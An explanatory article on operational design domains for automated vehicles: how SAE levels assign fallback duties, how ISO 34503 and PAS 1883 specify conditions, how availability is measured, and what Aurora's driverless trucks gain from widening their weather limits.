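# Automated driving that works only in most conditions: its value, its operational design domain and the risks at the edge

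## What an operational design domain is and who drives when it ends

An operational design domain ("the domain" from here on) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving automation system, such as certain roads, speeds, times of day or weather. Every system short of full automation has one.

A driverless truck might carry freight between two depots along a single motorway. Its makers designed it for dry weather and light rain, but not for ice. For most of the year, that limit has little effect on the operator. On an icy night, the truck should stay in the depot. If ice forms while the truck is on the road with nobody in the cab, it needs a way to end the trip without a driver.

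Bot Auto's automated trucks come close to this. According to the company's guidance for Texas emergency crews, they are ready for light rain, snow and fog, but in extreme weather a truck may look for a safe place and stop. The route ends there, and the truck does not start again.

Is an automated truck that cannot drive itself on ice worth having, when freight also has to move on icy nights? And what happens when the truck encounters ice? Both answers depend on exactly what the truck's limit is and who has to act when the truck reaches it.

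### The definition

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers, and known in the industry as J3016. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions may concern the environment, geography, time of day, or features that the road and its traffic must have or lack. One example is a truck that collects parts inside a sea port and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daytime and only on prescribed roads.

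A feature has one domain, however many conditions define it, and it works as designed only while all of them are met. Our truck may be on the right motorway, at the right hour and at a suitable speed, and still be outside its domain because the road is icy.

The edge of an operational design domain is not always sharp, because a brief change in conditions may not count as leaving it. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. When it meets a short stretch where the lines have worn away, it uses its digital map or follows the vehicle ahead, and it remains within its domain. When the lines later disappear for longer, it prompts the person to take over. The system must therefore detect when a passing change has become a domain exit (the moment when actual conditions stop matching the domain), even though it is nearing its limits at that point.

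### The driving task, the fallback and the stop

The system takes over the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. This consists of steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include choosing whether, when and where to travel. Keeping the truck in the depot because of a bad forecast is therefore a dispatcher's decision, although a Level 3 or Level 4 system should also refuse to engage outside its domain.

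*Fallback* is what the person or the system does after a failure or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A person who takes over may drive on to the destination, but a system that performs its own fallback has to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its lane, leave moving traffic first, or return to its base.

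The truck shows why SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. If ice forms under it, the truck still has to reach the hard shoulder, on a surface its designers excluded. SAE's definitions allow the system to operate outside its domain temporarily during a fallback, but the truck still needs enough grip to get there. Makers who exclude ice therefore have to design for it to some extent, either by having the truck stop before ice forms or by making sure it can creep across the ice to the shoulder.

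Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, see the same difficulty in vehicles that call on a remote driver where their own domain ends. If the radio link then fails, the automated driving system may have to make the final manoeuvre in conditions it was not built for, which they call "quite problematic". They add that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times, this response was unsafe. The simulation does not measure how often such a stop ends in a crash, but it does show that stopping is not always harmless. Stalled robotaxis that block a street are a milder form of the same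 problem.

### Who must act at a domain exit

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 0 and 1, a person clearly does the driving. The most useful way to distinguish the other levels is to ask who must act when the domain ends.

| Level | Who drives inside the domain | Who must notice the exit | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A person, while the system steers and controls speed | The person | The person, at once |
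| 3 | The system | The system, which issues a takeover request | The person, after the request |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system, unless a person chooses to drive |
| 5 | The system | Nobody, since there is no domain limit | The system, if conditions would defeat an ordinary driver too |

Level 2, officially called partial driving automation, is commonly known as driver assistance. The driver supervises the system throughout and decides whether it is appropriate to use. Under the definitions, systems at Levels 3 and 4 must monitor and enforce their own limits, but Level 2 systems need not. A truck driver who encounters ice while using a Level 2 system may therefore get no warning from it.

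At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must remain ready to respond. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can react to without having listened for it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the takeover request, and whether that is long enough is an empirical question. If nobody responds, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as a controlled stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, but Level 3 does not guarantee one. A person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the one who must act, because the levels describe the roles that designers assigned, not what people do. A Level 3 truck therefore needs a qualified person on call for the whole trip, in the cab or at remote controls.

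Level 4 removes that need. When the motorway ends, a Level 4 car may prompt its passenger to start driving, but if the passenger is asleep, the car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. The driverless truck on the icy motorway has to be Level 4.

Companies may still have staff who watch over such trucks from a distance. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives advice, such as a new path around unannounced roadworks, but the system continues to do all the driving, so the level stays the same. A truck is Level 3 if it relies on a remote driver to perform the fallback, even occasionally, or if it can stop by itself only where there is a free shoulder. SAE International rules out terms like "partial" Level 4 or Level 4.7 because they would blur how the driving is divided between person and system, which the levels are meant to settle.

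A Level 5 system has no domain limit. It can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying domains, also treats the Level 5 domain as unlimited. A Level 5 truck would still pull over and wait for glare ice, a flooded road or a white-out, as a Level 4 truck would. But unlike the Level 4 truck, it has to keep going when an ordinary driver could get through by slowing down.

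A system at a higher level of automation can be easier to build than one at a lower level. Shuttles on enclosed tracks at airports have run at Level 4 for decades, helped by physical barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A freight company that knows a truck is Level 4 therefore knows that no driver has to stand by, but it also needs to know the truck's operational design domain to work out how many of its trips the truck can make.

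### Design, capability and permission

People use "domain" loosely to mean the conditions a system is designed for, those it can actually handle, or those in which the operator or the law allows it to run. Strictly, only the first is the domain, and the three can differ.

Manufacturers set a system's operational design domain and assign its level of automation, and both describe what they intend the system to do. SAE International accepts that no complete set of tests would let outsiders verify a level.

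Developers need evidence of what the truck can actually do, and it is dangerous if that falls short of what the design assumes. If the makers have included light rain in the domain but the sensors cope badly with it, nothing prompts the truck to stop or call for help, because light rain counts as a permitted condition. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show enough, they may have to narrow the conditions.

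An automated driving system can also be capable of driving in conditions outside its operational design domain, in which case the limit loses the company business but does not make the system less safe. Developers deliberately go beyond the domain when they want to enlarge it. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes closed-course tests in which the company's robotaxis lose traction on ice. A car that recovers from a skid on a test track has some ability on ice, but that alone does not bring icy streets into the domain of a passenger service.

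The truck developer Aurora planned its growth in a similar order. According to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*, its launch domain covered highways in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 miles per hour. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company meant to add harsh weather later. Such weather is hard partly because, according to Aurora's *Capability spotlight stormy weather*, raindrops and snowflakes reflect the laser pulses that the truck's lidar uses to measure distance, which can produce what looks like a cloud around the vehicle. When this impairs perception, the truck alerts the company's command centre and finds a safe place to pull over.

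Legal permission to use a road is separate from a truck's ability to drive on it. By July 2026 Aurora was expanding its commercial driverless freight business and introducing a second generation of trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Yet it did not get its first California permit, which was for testing, until August. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak then received the state's first permits for autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union had sued to have the underlying rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). If the union wins, the trucks could lose access to those roads again without any change to their design or abilities.

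The official definitions do not entirely separate what the technology can do from what the company chooses to allow. In a footnote, SAE International concedes that a manufacturer may set the domain based on revenue or risk management as well as technical capability. That is hard to reconcile with its discussion of Level 5, where a vehicle that could drive anywhere still counts as having no domain limit if only law or business keeps it inside the United States. An outsider who learns that a truck does not run in snow cannot tell from that fact alone whether the truck would fail there or the company has chosen not to take the risk.

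FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, adds to the confusion by giving "current operational domain" as a synonym for operational design domain. That phrase normally means the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, and if the two terms meant the same thing, a vehicle could never leave its operational design domain.

### Where the term came from

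The levels go back to a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. SAE International largely adopted that scheme in the first edition of J3016 in January 2014 and added Level 5. The first edition used the term "driving modes" where later editions use "operational design domain". SAE International now advises against the older term because it leaves out many of the conditions that matter.

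SAE International developed the April 2021 edition of J3016 with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published its own version that August as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent to J3016 and differs only in number, name and minor editorial details. No newer edition of either has appeared in the standards catalogues, but ISO/SAE began work on a successor in August 2023, and the text is now a committee draft. A separate document, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), applies levels of automation to heavy vehicles, rated at more than 10,000 pounds.

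J3016 describes the roles of person and system in much more detail than the contents of a domain, because the range of possible domains is so wide. For example, it doesn't specify how to measure "light rain" or how much ice is too much.

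## How a domain is written down and how its coverage is measured

ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying domains, defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. For ice, the British specification on which ISO built has only a category, "icy", so the makers of our truck would have to choose a measure themselves, such as the temperature of the road surface.

The ISO standard provides a vocabulary for describing conditions and rules for combining them. Manufacturers set the limits themselves, but the limits must be objective enough for someone else to check. One company could exclude all rain and another could allow very heavy rain, and both could follow the standard.

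### The hierarchy of conditions

ISO sorts conditions into three groups, then splits each group into attributes and subattributes.

| Group | Main attributes | Examples for a motorway truck |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, basic road structures, temporary structures | Depot, motorway, slip road, tunnel, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, illumination, connectivity | Rain, crosswind, fog, darkness, satellite positioning |
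| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents, the vehicle itself | Congestion, motorcyclists, the truck's own speed |

Scenery is whatever stays in one place, even if its state changes, so a bridge that opens for ships is scenery. Its largest branch is the drivable area, which ISO divides into road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The truck's makers would specify its road by working down from drivable area to road type and then to motorway. They would add the speed limit and whether the motorway has active traffic management. Under "edge" they would describe the shoulder, since a heavy vehicle that may have to stop there needs a surface firmer than grass.

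Connectivity counts as an environmental condition. If the truck cannot drive safely without satellite positioning, a stretch of road where tall buildings block the signal is outside its domain, just as an icy stretch is.

PAS 1883, first published in 2020 by BSI, the British standards body, has detailed numerical classes for weather. The specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), counts rain as moderate from 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres an hour, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst beyond that. Developers may choose other classes, but they must state the period and the area over which they measure the rain. If a shower brings 12 millimetres an hour for ten minutes and then stops, the average over the hour is 2 millimetres, or light rain, although the truck drove through heavy rain. A radar average over several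 square kilometres can likewise understate a local downpour.

Wind needs two figures, an average speed over 2 to 10 minutes and a gust speed, the highest three-second average. Snowfall is light if visibility is more than a kilometre and heavy if it is less than half a kilometre. Fog has a stricter measure, the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which air dims a standard beam of light to 5 percent of its strength. Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. A fog limit in metres may therefore suit a truck's cameras but be a poor guide to how well its radar will work.

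### How statements form a border

A definition consists of statements that include conditions, exclude them, or allow them only in combination with others. PAS 1883 has an example from the Capri project, an off-road trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. One of its statements is "For rainfall, we allow [up to 10 mm/h]".

Under ISO's rules, anyone who includes a broad attribute in a domain also includes all its predefined subattributes, whether or not they are mentioned. If a truck's domain includes "rainfall" without setting a limit, the truck has to cope with a cloudburst. Likewise, if the makers include a depot as a zone, they include everything inside it, including any roundabouts, unless they explicitly exclude something.

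Mistakes are easy to make here, and the Capri example appears to contain one. A checklist version of the domain permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", while the version in sentences permits both without mentioning depth. Read strictly, the version in sentences allows the vehicles to drive in deep snow, which the checklist rules out.

Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024) define a domain by starting with the full range of conditions a vehicle might meet and removing those that are unsafe for its sensors and functions, rather than by listing permitted conditions. They then test what remains. This reduces the testing, but any danger that nobody thought of stays inside the domain.

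Conditional statements let the limit on one condition depend on another. In ISO's example, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in the rain. Driving at 60 km/h in the rain is therefore outside the domain, although the system may drive at that speed when it is dry and may drive more slowly in the rain. A checklist with a separate "yes" or "no" for speed and rain cannot express this. The vehicle can return to the domain by slowing down, without waiting for the weather to change.

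*Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) describes a domain in terms of sets. If the road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent, there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. The domain of a system for motorways without pedestrians contains one of them. Ten attributes with four values each would give more than a million combinations, so developers write rules instead of listing the permitted cases.

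A domain's limits can also include time. ISO gives the example of a domain that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. The vehicle then doesn't have to stop for every short burst, but its makers must show that it can drive safely in heavy rain for two minutes.

### From a British specification to a machine-readable format

The 2020 edition of PAS 1883, a British document, was a specification, so a company claiming to follow it had to meet its requirements. It covered the taxonomy but not the format of a definition. ISO developed the content into an international standard in August 2023 and added rules for the format. It also loosened some of the wording, for example by changing "shall" to "should" where the British text required developers to divide the drivable area into given attributes.

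BSI usually withdraws such a specification once its content becomes a British Standard. This time it kept the number and turned the document into guidance on using ISO 34503, published on 13 March 2025 as the 32-page *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain* (2025). BSI removed what the ISO standard had superseded, explained the grammar of statements more fully and added examples (BSI, 2025). According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guidance covers how to describe wind and rain across space and time, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

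A person still has to read a domain written in sentences, which becomes a problem when a developer simulates thousands of situations and has to sort them into those inside the domain, outside it and near its border. ASAM, an association that sets standards for vehicle development and testing, began work on a common format, OpenODD, in August 2022 and released the first version on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025).

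OpenODD is a data model and does not compete with ISO's taxonomy. It gives engineers a fixed way to represent attributes, their values and the rules that include or exclude them. They can write the same domain as a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in ASAM's language for describing test scenarios, and translate between these formats. Because the domain and the scenarios can share a language, a program can check which parts of the domain the tests have covered. ASAM wanted this check to include the domain's borders and required a format that both people and machines could read.

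*Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes another method, which expresses ISO's taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language, and links each test to the operating conditions it covers. With any of these formats, a program can detect that 2.6 millimetres of rain an hour exceeds a limit of 2.5, but testing is needed to establish whether 2.5 is the right limit for the truck's sensors.

### A sample domain beside a published one

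The truck's domain in this table, including every number, is invented. The other column lists the limits of Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system for private cars, as Shakeri summarised them in April 2024.

| Condition | Invented motorway truck | Drive Pilot, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | One named motorway between two depots, at least two lanes each way | Autobahn only, at least two lanes, no tunnels, visible lane markings |
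| Traffic | Any density | Heavy traffic only |
| Speed | Up to 80 km/h when dry, 60 km/h in rain | Up to 60 km/h |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute; up to 10 mm/h for no more than two minutes | Takeover request in heavy rain |
| Visibility | Meteorological optical range of at least 300 m | Takeover request in heavy fog |
| Wind | Ten-minute average up to 10 m/s, gusts up to 15 m/s | No limit in the summary |
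| Snow and ice | No snow; road surface at 3°C or above | Takeover request in snowstorms |
| Roadworks | Only if on the truck's map before departure, with lanes at least 3.5 m wide and a speed of up to 50 km/h; no traffic directed by hand | Takeover request at construction sites |

The truck's limits are precise enough to compare with measurements. At 75 km/h in 2 millimetres of rain an hour, the truck is outside its domain until it slows to 60 km/h. The surface temperature rule is a deliberately cautious stand-in for ice. It also excludes many cold, dry nights when the road is drivable, so the makers give up some coverage to have a limit they can check with a thermometer.

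Drive Pilot's limits on roads and speed are just as easy to check, but its weather limits are described in words, without numerical thresholds. "Heavy rain" might start at 7.6 millimetres an hour, as in PAS 1883, or at some other rate. Mercedes-Benz may well use exact thresholds internally, and a driver who only has to respond to a takeover request doesn't need them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the company's robotaxi domain near Phoenix in similar terms. The cars used roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour at any time of day, except in bad weather such as heavy rain and dust storms. An outsider with a complete weather record for Phoenix could not have worked out from this how many hours a year the service would be unavailable.

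Drive Pilot also needed heavy traffic, so its domain included congested motorways but not empty ones. A domain can therefore specify conditions the system needs, as well as the hazards to keep out that most people think of.

### Where the system has to work

Measuring coverage requires knowing both the system's limits and the conditions it will meet. ISO uses *target operational domain* for the real conditions in which a company expects to deploy the system. For our truck, that is the motorway all year round, including icy nights. The *current operational domain* is only what surrounds the vehicle at a given moment.

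ISO is less clear about how the target domain relates to the design domain. It says that the target domain will often be larger than the design domain, shortly afterwards says that the design domain can generally be expected to contain the target domain, and then allows for both cases. The first statement describes practice fairly, and the second makes sense as a requirement for a system that should never have to stop for the weather. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames ambiguous terms in earlier definitions for "numerous misunderstandings and misconceptions" in the field.

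If the target domain is larger than the one the system is designed for, the company needs a fallback for the conditions the design leaves out. It also has a coverage problem, whose size depends on how often the truck would meet those conditions.

### Why "95 percent of conditions" needs a unit

*Availability* is the share of wanted use that falls inside the domain. Only wanted use counts, because rain does not affect the operator when no freight has to move. The share can be measured in hours, miles or whole trips, and the three results can differ widely. None of them measures how much money the use is worth.

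Counting the combinations of conditions that a domain includes does not measure how much driving it covers. In Shakeri's example, the system for motorways without pedestrians covers one combination out of six, or 17 percent. Yet almost all motorway driving takes place in that combination. A domain could also include 95 percent of the combinations on a list and leave out the ones that occur every day.

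Coverage measured by time differs from coverage measured by distance when a car's average speed is different inside and outside the domain. A commuter whose car has a traffic-jam system like Drive Pilot might travel 10 kilometres in a jam at 20 km/h and 20 kilometres on open road at 120 km/h. The jam takes 30 minutes and the open road takes 10. The system is available for a third of the distance and three-quarters of the time, but for none of the commuter's journeys from start to finish.

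A driverless truck usually has to be able to drive the whole trip, because nobody is in the cab to drive the missing part. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes a planned service that will haul sand for oil and gas wells in Texas. The route is 60 miles long, with 80 percent of it on Interstate 20. A truck that could drive only on interstates would cover 48 of the 60 miles but could not make a delivery without human drivers at the ends.

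Weather has the same effect on longer routes. Suppose a trip consists of four one-hour segments, and each segment is inside the domain 95 percent of the time. If the segments are independent, the chance that all four are inside is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so 81 percent of trips stay inside from start to finish. If the segments are perfectly correlated, they are all inside or all outside together, and the figure is 95 percent. The operator would see 95 percent of hours in both cases, but in the first it would lose almost four times as many trips.

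Assuming that segments are independent gives a figure close to the lowest possible. The lowest is 80 percent (1 − 4 × 0.05), which occurs if no trip has more than one bad segment. Real weather usually lies between the extremes, because an hour of good conditions makes another more likely. If having one segment inside the domain raises the chance for the next from 95 to 97.5 percent, the chance that the whole trip is inside the domain is 0.95 × 0.975³, or 88 percent.

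Where a route falls in this range depends partly on the kind of rain it gets. Khastgir distinguishes between rain from large weather systems and convective rain, which comes in showers and can be very intense. A large system can cover all four segments at once, which brings the figure closer to 95 percent, while scattered showers may hit one segment and miss the rest, bringing it closer to 80 percent.

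The longer the trip, the further the share of trips completed inside the domain can fall below the share of hours inside it. Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles, about 16 hours at motorway speed. If 95 percent of hours are inside the domain, between 20 and 95 percent of such trips could run without an exit. The figure would be 44 percent if whether each hour fell inside the domain were independent of the other hours.

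An annual average also doesn't show when in the year a truck is unavailable. A truck that is available for 95 percent of hours is unavailable for 438 hours a year. Spread evenly, that is 72 minutes a day. If those hours all fall in three winter months, the truck is unavailable for about a fifth of the winter and available for the rest of the year. A haulier would plan quite differently for the two cases.

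### Estimates from weather, road and trip data

To calculate availability, the company takes a record of the trips it wants to make, matches every segment with the road and the weather at that time, and checks each one against the domain. It then adds up the hours, miles or complete trips that pass. This is simple in principle, but the weather record is often coarser than the domain's limits. For example, hourly rainfall from the nearest station cannot show whether the rain exceeded a one-minute limit on a particular bridge.

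NIST, the US standards agency, funded a public online tool from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that shows monthly weather, types of route and crash data for 30 large American cities (NIST, 2022). Developers can use it to compare cities or to write a domain that suits one. Because the weather figures are monthly, they can show that one city is wetter than another but not how many four-hour trips would stay dry.

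For private cars, the length of each automated stretch matters as well as the total. Laberteaux, Hamza and colleagues (2017), in *Method for Gauging Usage Opportunities for Partially Automated Vehicles*, assumed that drivers want the system active for as much of their driving time as possible and prefer long unbroken stretches to repeatedly taking back control. They took second-by-second records of real trips from travel surveys in California and Atlanta and applied simplified models of a partially automated car's capabilities. A fuzzy inference system, which works with degrees rather than only yes or no, then estimated the fraction of driving time that reached a given quality of use, with an unbroken hour of automation scoring higher than the same hour split into ten stretches.

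The results varied widely, and the researchers thought that more detailed trip data would narrow the range. Their main contribution is the method, because the results depend heavily on which automated system one assumes. The method also measures how attractive a system would be to a person who can take over, so it does not apply to a truck with an empty cab.

The most informative figure from actual operations comes from Aurora, which reported in its February 2026 letter that bad weather of all types had constrained its driverless operations in Texas "roughly 40% of the time" during 2025. That is a large share for a southern state where snow is rare. Aurora does not define "time", which could mean hours of the year or hours of planned driving, and a constrained operation might be a cancelled run, a delayed one or one with a person on board. We therefore cannot infer that the trucks were available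 for 60 percent of trips.

The same letter reports 100 percent on-time performance for customers. Both figures can be true if Aurora delivered the affected loads in other ways or agreed on delivery times that allowed for the weather. Customers could not learn anything about the domain from the on-time figure alone.

Aurora has since added rain, fog and heavy wind to the conditions in which its trucks can run without a driver. In its *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), Aurora had predicted that this would let them handle "almost all observed weather conditions in the Sun Belt", the southern band of US states. The prediction has no unit, so "almost all" could refer to kinds of weather, hours or trips. After the change, Aurora wrote of a "step-change in potential availability" but did not publish a new percentage to compare with the earlier 40 percent.

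## How much a system is worth if it works in most conditions

Whether automated trucks make money for their operator depends on what it gains from each automated trip and what it pays when a truck cannot go or has to stop on the way. An operator can therefore lose money on trucks that are available for 95 percent of trips, or make money on trucks that are available for only 60 percent.

### The argument for partial availability

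Customers pay for freight by the load, so a delivery that reaches Houston on a dry Tuesday is worth the same to the customer whether or not the truck could have driven on icy roads on Wednesday. Ferries and tower cranes also stop in high winds, and they still make money for their owners.

Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, points to the thin margins in haulage and thinks automation will be key to his customers' growth if it "can work around the clock", according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). The law limits how many hours a human can drive, so a driverless truck that stays parked in bad weather may still haul more in a year than one with a driver. Aurora expects its sand trucks in Texas to run for more than 20 hours a day and to roughly double the customer's capacity.

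Developers can also choose easy territory. Brad Templeton, who writes about automated cars, pointed out in *When snow or bugs shut down an entire robotaxi fleet* (2019) that developers have plenty of places to start where snow is not a problem. Aurora began in the South, and argues that American interstates are so alike that its trucks can move quickly from one to the next. According to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company validated driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that the founder of Kodiak, a competitor, also prioritizes highways.

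Human drivers can still carry the loads that fall outside an automated truck's domain. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) presented the company's trucks as a supplement to a haulier's existing drivers. On this view, a haulier loses nothing by using a truck with a narrow domain, and income from the first routes helps to pay for widening it.

The weak point is the assumption that a driver will be free on the icy Wednesday and will cost no more than before.

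### A formula for net value

Suppose customers request *N* trips, and the system can serve a share *a* of them. This is availability measured in trips. The net value is then

net value = N[ab − aec − (1 − a)k] − F

Here *b* is the benefit of an automated trip compared with what the operator would otherwise have done. For a truck, this is mainly the driver's pay saved, minus the developer's fee. Aurora cites an industry estimate of about $1 a mile for labour, so automating a 600-mile run saves about $600 before Aurora's fee.

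The number of domain exits per automated trip is *e*, and the average cost of an exit is *c*. That average includes the cost of recovering the vehicle, late deliveries and any crashes. *k* is the extra cost of backup for each trip the system cannot serve. *F* is the fixed cost, which does not change with the number of trips.

A hypothetical service receives 1,000 trip requests and has a fixed cost of $2,000. Each automated trip brings a benefit of $10. Exits occur once per 100 automated trips and cost $100 each, and backup costs $15 per unserved trip. At 95 percent availability, the 950 automated trips bring a benefit of $9,500. Exits cost $950, and backup for the other 50 trips costs $750. Subtracting these and the fixed cost leaves $5,800.

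| Case | Benefit | Exits | Backup | Fixed cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% available | $9,500 | −$950 | −$750 | −$2,000 | +$5,800 |
| 95% available, each exit costs $1,000 | $9,500 | −$9,500 | −$750 | −$2,000 | −$2,750 |
| 60% available | $6,000 | −$600 | −$6,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,600 |
| 60% available, backup costs nothing extra | $6,000 | −$600 | $0 | −$2,000 | +$3,400 |

The service with 60 percent availability and free backup is worth over $6,000 more than the one with 95 percent availability and expensive exits. A buyer who compared only availability would have chosen the wrong one.

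If an exit costs $1,000 and happens once per 100 trips, exits cost an average of $10 per trip. That uses up the whole benefit, so the operator would lose its $2,000 fixed cost even if the system could start every trip. The operator has to make exits rarer or cheaper before better availability can help.

With the original figures, the service breaks even at an availability of

(k + F/N) / (b − ec + k) = (15 + 2) / (10 − 1 + 15) ≈ 71 percent

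If backup costs nothing extra, the break-even point falls to 22 percent. The cost of backup also determines how much a wider domain is worth. One more percentage point of availability means ten more automated trips, which are worth $240 if each saves $15 on backup but $90 if backup is free. A haulier with idle drivers therefore has less reason to pay for a truck that can handle heavier rain.

Widening the domain can even reduce the system's value. Suppose the developer includes heavier rain. Availability rises from 95 to 97 percent, but exits double to two per 100 trips because heavy rain often turns into something worse. The company serves 20 more trips, but the net value falls from $5,800 to $5,310.

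### What night and bad weather added to Aurora's trucks

Aurora's first driverless trucks, which ran between Dallas and Houston from the end of April 2025, drove only by day and in clear weather. Bad weather constrained them roughly 40 percent of the time that year. If it had always stopped them, a truck limited to about 12 hours of daylight could have run for about 7 hours a day on average. A human driver in the United States can legally drive for 11, so at launch the truck may well have been available for less of the day than a single driver.

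Aurora added night driving in July and wrote that it "more than doubles" the potential use of a truck, which is plausible for this route. Dallas and Houston are about 240 miles apart, so a round trip takes around eight hours, and a truck can complete only one in daylight. If it also drives at night, it can complete two in a day, with hours left for loading and fuel.

In October Aurora opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. According to Trucking Dive (2025), the company described it as hard to staff and hard for a driver to finish in one day. The benefit per trip should be higher on such a route, because a human driver who reaches the legal driving limit just short of El Paso has to rest before delivering.

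Aurora had planned to add driving in rain and heavy wind by the end of 2025. It announced both, along with driving in fog, on 11 February 2026, in its fourth software release since April 2025 by Transport Topics' count. That release evidently did not cover all rain, since Aurora wrote in May that its next one would add "more severe rain" and the full range of complex roadworks on its highway routes. Aurora was also preparing its network to reroute trucks during a trip, which could save some trips that would otherwise run into a storm or a closed road.

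The mileage figures do not show how much the added weather helped. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the trucks had passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025. They had passed 250,000 in January and 370,000 in April. That is about 150,000 miles in the roughly three months before the weather release and about 120,000 in a similar period around and after it. But Aurora had cut its fleet of ten driverless trucks early in 2026 to free vehicles for validating routes and preparing new hardware, so fewer trucks could have been running on more days.

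The punctuality record does not settle the matter either. In mid-2025, Aurora labelled its on-time figure an "Aurora-Controlled Rate", which suggests that it excludes delays with outside causes. The company did not say whether storms counted as an outside cause.

For more than a year, these driverless trucks carried an observer in the cab. Paccar, which builds the Peterbilt trucks that Aurora was using, asked for the observers shortly after the launch. Aurora said on its *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that the observer did not operate the truck and had no responsibility to do so. The observer's presence matters little for judging the software's driving but a lot for *b*, because a haulier that replaces a driver with an observer still has a person to pay, even if the system handles every mile.

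That changed in July 2026, when Aurora began running its second-generation system on International trucks with nobody behind the wheel. Aurora (2026) reported on its second-quarter earnings call that its trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. About 25 trucks were operating, only a handful of which were the new International trucks, and the company expected to have more than 200 by the end of the year.

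Aurora's revenue for the quarter was $2 million, against $7 million in direct costs. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026), the overall loss was $270 million, most of it from research and development. Aurora could not close that gap with 25 trucks, even if they could drive in all weather. It needs many more trips to cover its fixed costs, and a wider domain helps mainly by opening routes and persuading customers to order trucks.

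Aurora expected a fleet of more than 200 trucks to bring in revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, or roughly $400,000 per truck. At that rate, a truck loses about $4,000 in revenue for each percent of the year it sits parked when it could have been hauling. In October FleetOwner reported that Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level.

### Twelve hours of automated driving against eleven

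If a truck could run for 20 hours a day in good conditions and was available 60 percent of the time, it would average

20 × 0.60 = 12 hours a day

Federal rules let a freight truck driver drive at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and weekly limits lower the long-run average. So even with the poor availability of 2025, an automated truck that ran day and night could drive slightly more hours than one human driver. With 95 percent availability, it would average 19 hours a day.

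The 12 hours could be too low, since the weather may only have delayed some of the constrained runs. But the 20 hours come from the plan for the sand route, where the customer needs deliveries around the clock. Another customer might not have enough freight to keep a truck busy overnight.

Real use was well below 20 hours a day in the spring of 2026. Aurora reported that its trucks for the haulier Werner were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week. At 60 miles an hour, 4,000 miles takes 67 hours, or about nine and a half hours a day. That is good use of a truck, but a human driver can also drive that long on a given day. Aurora expects that its trucks will be able to run more than twice as much as its customers' trucks do now.

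The sand customer would also care how the operating hours are spread out. A truck that runs 20 hours a day for six days and then sits idle for four averages 12 hours a day, but wells that operate around the clock need a steady supply. During the four idle days, someone would have to bring in human drivers or draw on sand stored at the well.

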